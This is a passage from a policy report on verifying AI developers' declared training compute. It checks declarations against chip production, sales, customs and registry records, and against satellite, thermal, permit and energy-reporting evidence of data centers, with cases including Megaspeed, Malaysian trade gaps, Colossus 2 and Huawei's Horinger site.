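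Tiers 2 and 3 need a different safeguard, because a developer could calculate several figures and submit the lowest. A developer chooses the numbers of parameters and tokens when planning a run, so it can make a model-based estimate before training starts. A regulator could require the developer to file that estimate and its method in advance, use the same method afterwards, and explain any difference. If the developer changed its method for a later model, it would have to recalculate its estimates for earlier models, as countries do for earlier years in their emissions inventories.

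## Checking declared compute against chip production, sales and trade

The hardware formula for training compute depends on the number of chips, which a reviewer often knows only from the developer's declaration. But other companies kept records when they made those chips, sold them and shipped them across borders. Energy statisticians have long used similar records to check how much fuel a country burned.

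### Fuel accounts that should balance

Statisticians can calculate a country's coal use in two ways. They can add up what power stations, factories and households burned, or they can work out how much coal was available:

coal produced + imported − exported − added to stockpiles = coal used

In its guidelines, the IPCC asks compilers to estimate CO2 from fuel both ways. The results normally agree to within about 5%, so a larger gap is a reason to look for a mistake.

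*The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) found a much larger gap between two sets of official Chinese statistics. CO2 emissions for 2010 were 1.4 billion tonnes higher when calculated from the provinces' energy figures than from the national ones, a difference about as large as Japan's annual emissions. Most of the difference came from coal. It was not obvious which set was wrong. Provincial officials had an interest in reporting fast growth and could count the same coal twice when it crossed a provincial border, while national statisticians could easily miss small mines and factories.

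In 2015 China's statistics office raised its national coal figures for earlier years by up to 17%, after an economic census found businesses that its regular surveys had missed. The figure for 2012 rose by about 600 million tonnes. The revision moved the national total closer to the provincial one, so at least part of the gap between them had been a real undercount. Researchers had found the gap by comparing the two sets of statistics, without measuring anything, but the correction took another three years.

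### The chip balance

The same arithmetic works for AI chips. For a country, counting from the year the first ones arrived,

chips made + imported − exported − retired = chips installed + chips in store

The left side gives the number of chips that should be in the country. If the declared totals for its data centers and warehouses are lower, someone has to account for the difference. For a single company, purchases replace the first two terms and sales replace exports.

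| Term | Who has the records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Chip factories and designers | They treat the numbers as trade secrets |
| Imported, exported | Customs offices on both sides of the border | Trade codes do not separate AI chips from other computer parts |
| Retired | Owners and recyclers | Few outsiders check |
| Installed | Data center operators | This is the declaration under test |
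| In store | Server assemblers, distributors, buyers | The number changes every week |

A balance is feasible because few companies make the parts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the calculating part of leading AI chips and packages it with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of this memory and about 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They used only about 11% of the world's most advanced silicon wafers, because phones and PCs also use them.

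An inspector would therefore learn more from memory and packaging orders than from wafer orders. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 100,000 undeclared B300s would contain nearly 29 million gigabytes. One of three companies must have sold that memory.

China is the hardest country for which to balance declared compute against chip records. Its main chip designer, Huawei, relied on TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. Outsiders don't know how many of those stacks are still in storage and could be used to make chips without a new shipment that would reveal them. This uncertainty matters a great deal for an estimate of China's total compute but hardly affects a world total, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page forecasts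 that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Estimating sales from outside

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so outside trackers work backwards from money:

chips sold = revenue from a chip model ÷ average price

If Nvidia earned $10 billion from a chip that sold for $28,000, it sold about 357,000 of them. If the price could have been between $25,000 and $32,000, it sold between 313,000 and 400,000. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales this way and how it handles companies that publish less.

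| Designer | Starting point | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own reported revenue | 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025 | 8% above and 15% below Nvidia's figures |
| Google | Revenue of its supplier, Broadcom | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs by the end of 2025 | 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Amazon | The size of two data centers | 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025 | 2 to 3 million |
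| Huawei | Other analysts' estimates | 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | 450,000 to 620,000 |

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI uses this revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, dividing it between chip models using the company's comments to investors and taking prices from press reports and analysts. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwells outside China, which gave a rare chance to check the estimates. Epoch AI's errors for the two generations nearly cancel, so its total is about 2% below Nvidia's.

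The comparison for the Hoppers is partly circular, though. Epoch AI fixed a bug that had been lowering its count, and the new count came out above Nvidia's. It then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to roughly where it had been. The Blackwell error is probably a better guide to how far off such an estimate can be.

Google's TPUs take more steps to estimate. Broadcom, which supplies them, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% came from custom processors, and You and colleagues attribute roughly $12 billion to Google. They estimate the price of a chip by adding Broadcom's likely profit to the cost of the parts. This gives $9,800 to $14,700 for the newest model in the dataset, compared with $8,000 to $13,000 in other published estimates. In January 2026 they changed their assumptions about profit margins and about when Google moved to newer models.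 Their estimate of the number of chips rose by 5%, but their estimate of total computing power rose by 36%, which is more than the current error range allows in either direction.

The Amazon figure starts from two sites in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite data and Amazon's own statements point to about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI assumes these are about half of all Trainium2s in use. The estimate may be sensible, but it comes from the "installed" side of the balance, so a reviewer could not use it to check what Amazon declares for those buildings.

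Projections for Huawei in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips and the US Commerce Department projected 200,000, possibly because the department counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI mostly sides with SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, but Epoch AI's error range is much narrower than the gap between the two projections.

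Sales figures don't show who has the chips now. Epoch AI estimates ownership from company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies had just over 5% (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI had roughly another 3%. The remaining fifth or so, about 4 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, was spread over many smaller cloud companies and other buyers.

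Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips went. It estimates that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The two shares cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, some of which may appear in customs records.

### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to investigative reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia cataloged the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000:

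136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 unaccounted for

That is 37% of the imports. Because most of the 50,000 were probably Blackwells, Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under a month.

Such a gap could have several innocent explanations. Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's count or been sitting in crates, Nvidia may not have visited every site, and Megaspeed may have lawfully resold some of the hardware. Nvidia's number is also an equivalent calculated from servers and racks, so a mistake about whether a GB200 means one GPU or two would change it. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 were diverted. A company with an innocent explanation should be able to support it with evidence, since inspectors can check resale invoices and open crates. In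 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the US Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. In February 2026, Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of any offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive, although they believed she had knowingly played down her role in the company.

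In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a trade blacklist. The data center operator DayOne then moved to end its contract with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)). Eighteen megawatts can power perhaps 10,000 Blackwells, so anyone counting 86,000 GPUs would have to visit many sites of that size. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). The Malaysian minister Saifuddin declined to say whether the authorities had found evidence of diversion (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)).

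### Malaysia and China: $0.6 billion exported, $3.8 billion imported

A shipment from one country to another should appear in both countries' trade statistics. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two sets of figures for servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference were Blackwell chips at about $40,000 each, it would amount to about 80,000 chips.

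Smuggled goods can show up in Chinese statistics because selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so the importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The exporter has a good reason to lie to Malaysian customs, because since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for shipping US-origin AI chips. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 server units that an exporter had declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). Another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components, came to light in October, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If those shipments had gone through, China might have recorded them as servers and Malaysia might have recorded them as something else.

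Ordinary differences in bookkeeping could also produce a gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these add only a few percent. A larger gap could arise because China records imports by the country where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia does make servers, and TrendForce (2025) notes that Super Micro's new capacity in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Even a real gap in the server trade may not involve AI chips, since many servers contain none.

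In the title, Juniewicz claims only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, which seems right. A reviewer could test the Hong Kong explanation by looking for matching Malaysian exports to Hong Kong and Singapore. A reviewer could also check Taiwan's export statistics, which Tom's Hardware reported showed a steep rise in computer shipments to Malaysia soon after the US tightened its chip controls in late 2023.

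Individual shipment records are more specific than national totals but reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, looked for shipments whose paperwork named restricted Nvidia GPUs. It found 50, worth a total of $13.4 million, that traders had sent on to Hong Kong or mainland China from Malaysia, Vietnam or India over three years. Their total value is less than half a percent of the Malaysian trade gap, and C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount.

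### Two estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI has also tried to estimate how many chips smugglers took into China by the end of 2025, including those nobody noticed. It did so from two directions. One starts with chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains:

chips smuggled = chips in known allegations × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. The Supermicro case, at about 141,000, is an indictment alleging that employees of the server maker diverted $2.5 billion worth of hardware, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Most of the allegations are unproven, although in one small case, involving 1,776 H100s, a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China.

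Nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detected about 25% of it, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly because tax authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion. A detection rate of 25% implies four smuggled chips in total for each one known to have reached China, and a rate of 10% implies ten. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

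The other estimate starts from dealers inside China:

chips smuggled = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

Journalists found roughly 70 to 100 chip dealers in 2024. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The *Financial Times* reported that another sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. Epoch AI assumes that each dealer handles about 200 to 12,000 chips in a normal year, and gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

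Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results, giving more weight to the first method. The combined median is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower, probably too narrow, because averaging reduces errors only if they are at least partly independent, and some of the same cases and perhaps the same chips appear in both estimates. Two other groups got similar results, but one of them, ChinaTalk, based its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI also used that work for its count of dealers.

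The agreement supports the modest conclusion that smuggling was large enough to matter for China, where 660,000 would be about a third of all compute. It does not establish whether the right number is 300,000 or 1.5 million. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which never enter China.

### Registers and location checks

A chip register would replace these estimates with a record of every AI chip's serial number, owner and site, updated at each sale as car registers are. Manufacturers already keep some of this information. In November 2026 the server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace machines reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

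With a register, inspectors can check a sample instead of counting everything. If a share f of the listed chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 37% of the chips were missing, as at Megaspeed, an inspector who checked ten at random would find a gap 99% of the time, but if only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Inspectors have to return because an owner can move the hardware after they leave. A Chinese broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

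A register would also make it harder to hide undeclared chips, because their supplier would then have fewer chips than its own account listed. The obvious way around this is to report working chips as scrap. Epoch AI's sales data don't subtract retired chips, and many of the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 are now reaching the end of their expected life of three to six years. The register's operator would have to require proof that an owner had destroyed a chip before removing it from the list.

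Visiting sites is expensive, so governments have become interested in chips that can show where they are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study of ways to check where chips are, conducted at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise and colleagues compared physical inspections, mailing chips in, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged only physical inspections and "ping-based" location good enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

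In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 400 km away. It cannot be in Shanghai, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The check assumes that the right chip is answering, which depends on a secret key inside it.

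CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two neighboring data centers, and a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The article also reports Nvidia's 30 November announcement that it will require cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Reuters described as a measure against smuggling. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

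Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells by October 2025, so the tool probably covers less than 2% of its chips. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Blackwell and newer models support. A well-resourced adversary may also be able to fake a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips.

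### What size of false declaration would show up

Even when everyone reports honestly, chip sales rarely match the compute declared in data centers, because sales are growing so fast. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that rate, the last three months account for roughly a fifth of all the compute ever sold. If chips take three months to get from the factory into a working data center, about a fifth of the total is legitimately still on its way.

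Some chips wait much longer to be installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China. A reviewer who compared sales with installed chips and left out storage would conclude that more than half a million chips were missing.

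Suppose a country has bought a million H100s. An outside tracker might know its purchases to within 15%, the size of Epoch AI's error on Blackwells, and the number in storage to within 10% of the total. Emissions compilers would combine these uncertainties as √(15² + 10²), or about 18%. The government could therefore leave 180,000 chips out of its declaration without the tracker being sure that anything was wrong.

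If manufacturers let a reviewer see their delivery records, purchases might be known to within 1%, and proof of storage and scrapping might bring the rest to within 3%. The uncertainty would fall to about 3%, or 32,000 chips. These percentages are guesses, but the difference between the two cases is realistic because most of the improvement comes from records that companies already keep.

At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s can reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. The outside tracker would miss a hidden cluster of that size, but the reviewer with delivery records would not. Both would miss a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time. A national chip balance therefore cannot support a claim that nobody in a large country trained a model above the EU threshold.

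For a single company, the same percentages amount to far fewer chips. An 18% gap at a cloud company with 20,000 H100s is 3,600 chips, which would take nearly three months to reach the EU's threshold. Megaspeed's gap was twice that percentage, and import records and one inventory were enough to reveal it. Companies like these hold much of the fifth of the world's compute that is hardest for outsiders to trace, so regulators would do best to start with them.

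## Checking declared data centers with satellite images, permits and power data

A chip balance can show that a company has declared fewer chips than it bought, but not which building's figure is wrong. To find the error, a reviewer has to check each declared site. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

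### From fans to chips

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for this kind of check that starts with locating the site. If the operator hasn't declared an address, news stories, permits and company announcements often narrow the search to a city or county. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at about ten meters per pixel, show where builders have cleared land. To count cooling fans, an analyst needs about 30 centimeters per pixel, and a recent image that sharp costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

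The analyst then looks for three things that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse:

- cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top
- backup generators, which are rows of similar boxes without fans
- a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States it is usually an open lot full of cables and metal boxes, but in China a building often covers it.

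From the type of cooling unit, its size and the number of fans, the analyst estimates how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of its computers. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

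The last step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the other computing equipment in the building. In one recent Nvidia server design, the two together come to about 1.74.

Suppose an operator declares 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a site where the image shows 60 chillers, each able to remove 1.65 MW of heat. That is 99 MW of cooling, or 90 MW of IT power if the cooling overhead is 1.1. A B200 in such a server uses up to 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 watts with both overheads, so the site could run about 43,000 chips. The declared number is 16% higher, well within the method's error. If the operator had declared 20,000, the reviewer would have good reason to ask what the rest of the cooling was for.

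Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a data center. Epoch AI usually infers the chip model from the date the building opened and what its owner was buying about three months earlier. The purchase information comes from the same kind of sales estimates as the chip balance, so an error in those estimates could affect both checks.

### Omaha and Abilene

At Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI could compare its cooling estimate with a permit. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling:

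144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. If some of the towers are spares, the building's computers need less cooling than the towers can provide.

Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses and Oracle owns, is a better test of the whole method because Epoch AI found six sources of information about its power capacity. Some are direct reports, and others are Epoch AI's own calculations from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. The resulting estimates of total facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy figure.

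Some of the six estimates start from numbers that the companies published, so the six are not all independent. They would still make a false declaration harder to maintain, because an operator understating the site's size would need permits, business partners' statements and visible equipment that all matched the false figure. Permits are especially useful because companies file them for reasons other than verification. A data center with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and each one's capacity. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though it is increasingly lower at the largest AI sites.

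### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value is therefore probably between about 70 and 140 MW, with about a one-in-five chance that it lies outside that range.

In tests so far, the errors in Epoch AI's model have been smaller than a factor of 1.4. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and where there was some other figure to compare with, the model gave between 77% and 118% of it. But the errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference data, so the factor of 1.4 is probably a better guide for a new site. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two, because the same unit can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator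 runs it.

The largest known error came from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, which use water, and calculated 1.5 GW for one building. The mistake was easy to notice because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, and Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The same kind of mistake at another site might produce an estimate that is wrong by half but looks reasonable.

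Some sites have no visible fans to count. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, so analysts have to rely on permits, generators and Amazon's disclosures. This is a serious gap because Amazon owns the largest AI data center by IT power that Epoch AI knows of, a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

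When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025)). By 3 December 2026, it covered 96 sites with an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total, so Epoch AI calculates it from its estimates of chip sales.

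The missing half probably differs from the half that Epoch AI has found. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, which attract more news coverage, and most of the sites in its database are American. Many of the missing sites may be below 100 MW. A satellite image gives a site's exact location, but adding up the known sites does not give a national total. An air-monitoring station has the opposite weakness, since it can detect an excess of a gas from a whole region without locating the factory that emitted it.

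### The gigawatt at Colossus 2

Outsiders have already used these methods to check companies' public claims. The best-documented case is Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at xAI's Colossus 2, or roughly 200 MW of cooling (*xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*). Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from about two weeks later and also estimated 200 MW. In January 2026 Musk presented the site as the first AI facility to use a gigawatt, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling in satellite images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. It concluded that the site could not cool that many chips at full power even in winter, and expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt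 in May.

SpaceX later gave its own figures in the filing for its share sale, where a false statement can have legal consequences. The first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches each phase in the filing to what the images show.

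| Date | What the images show | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Turbines connected, batteries apparently complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| January 2026 | More chillers, and a first array of large fans almost finished | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | First array working, second about half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

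In January, the site had about a quarter of the announced gigawatt, or about a third counting the whole facility instead of only the computers. The cooling estimate of 350 MW was well above the 239 MW then in use, probably because builders install cooling before the chips that need it. The estimate was still accurate enough to refute a claim several times too high.

Future capacity is harder to estimate than current capacity. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. In April, the site's IT power was still only 490 MW.

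The June figure relies more on the company than the earlier ones do. The 946 MW comes from the filing's description of the next phase of expansion, while Epoch AI calculated about 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the power supply. The differences are small, and Epoch AI reasonably concluded that the expansion had happened. But a formal review should list the company's figure and the outside estimate in separate columns, because a later reader might otherwise mistake the company's figure for independent confirmation of its claim.

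The Federation of American Scientists found a smaller exaggeration in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the first phase to December 2026.

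Khazna and xAI both overstated their progress, as companies do when they want to impress investors and customers. A developer under a compute limit would instead have an incentive to understate its capacity. The method should detect that too, because excess cooling is as visible as missing cooling, but such a developer would also have a reason to choose a building like Amazon's.

### Thermal images of xAI's turbines

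An ordinary photograph shows equipment but rarely shows whether it is running. This mattered at xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, where the company had brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power. In January 2025, xAI applied for air permits for 15 turbines. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said xAI was operating only 15.

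The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, photographed 35 turbines at the site from an aircraft. The photographs alone could not disprove the claim, because 20 of the turbines could have been idle. So the group also took thermal images in April 2025, which showed heat coming from 33 of the 35 (DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*).

After public complaints, xAI began to remove turbines. In July it received a permit for 15, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October. The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power Colossus 2. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued, alleging that the company was running 27 turbines there without an air permit. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, announced the case in *NAACP Sues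 xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

Thermal images could test claims about computing in a similar way. If an operator declares that a building is empty or that its chips are switched off, heat from the cooling units is evidence against the claim. But one image covers only one moment, so a reviewer would need a series to check a claim about a month of training. The Memphis images also depended on permission to fly, which a government could refuse, but satellites may avoid this problem. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation expects will show heat from data center buildings and their equipment.

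### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn without the operator's help. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The north zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so the researchers judged them unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate. Four completed buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling, enough for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

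They then looked for signs that these buildings were running. In one image, what looks like water vapor hangs above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored "ghosts" because the blades moved while the satellite camera recorded different colors at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings showed such signs, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to start operating in December 2026.

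The 286 MW is what the buildings could support if they were full. According to one report, about 76% of server racks in the wider Horinger area were occupied. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies that share to each building, which gives 170 MW for the three working buildings and 216 MW with the fourth. Satellite images cannot confirm the occupancy figure, and it could easily be wrong for Huawei's own buildings.

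To estimate the number of chips from the site's power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, so most of the uncertainty comes from what is inside the building. Cottier and Bye also compared the estimate with Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would have about 11% of all 910Cs. That share is believable for a flagship site, but the sales figures are also estimates.

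Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only about 7% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The compute figure depends on knowing whose chips are in the building. If Huawei had filled it with smuggled Nvidia chips, the same cooling could support more than twice as much computing, and the roof would look the same in satellite images.

### What operators and utilities report

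Electricity records are a second check, since they can show how much power a site used over a year, while a count of cooling units shows only how much it could use.

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report that power, their total electricity use and how much of it their computers use, along with figures for water, waste heat and renewable energy. A site with roughly 400 H100s would meet the threshold.

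Only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (35%) reported in the first round, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025).

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
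| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The 35% is not a true compliance rate, because nobody knew how many data centers were large enough to have to report. The assessment's estimate of the total came partly from an online directory that operators join voluntarily. About a fifth of the data centers that reported were below the 500 kW threshold, so some of those that did not report may also have been exempt. A regulator that wanted complete reports on AI computing would need its own list of sites before the first deadline.

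Many of the figures that operators did report look wrong. Installed IT power averaged 17,075 kW, but the computers' electricity use averaged 15.5 million kWh a year, a constant load of only about 1,760 kW. These averages would mean that Europe's data centers run at a tenth of their capacity. The medians, 1,287 kW of installed power and 5.4 million kWh a year, are more believable because they imply a load of about 610 kW, or nearly half of capacity. Some operators probably entered numbers in the wrong unit. A reviewer can find such errors by comparing two lines of the same form, just as an emissions reviewer can compare fuel use with reported emissions.

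The second round did not solve these problems. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concludes that worries about confidentiality compromised it and that data quality remained poor. The EU publishes only national and EU-wide totals, so outsiders cannot check one building's report against its cooling towers. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) accuses EU leaders of siding with technology companies against disclosure and describes a legal challenge to obtain the data. In *Revealed* (2026), the journalists Schmidt and Joyner made their own estimates for thousands of European projects.

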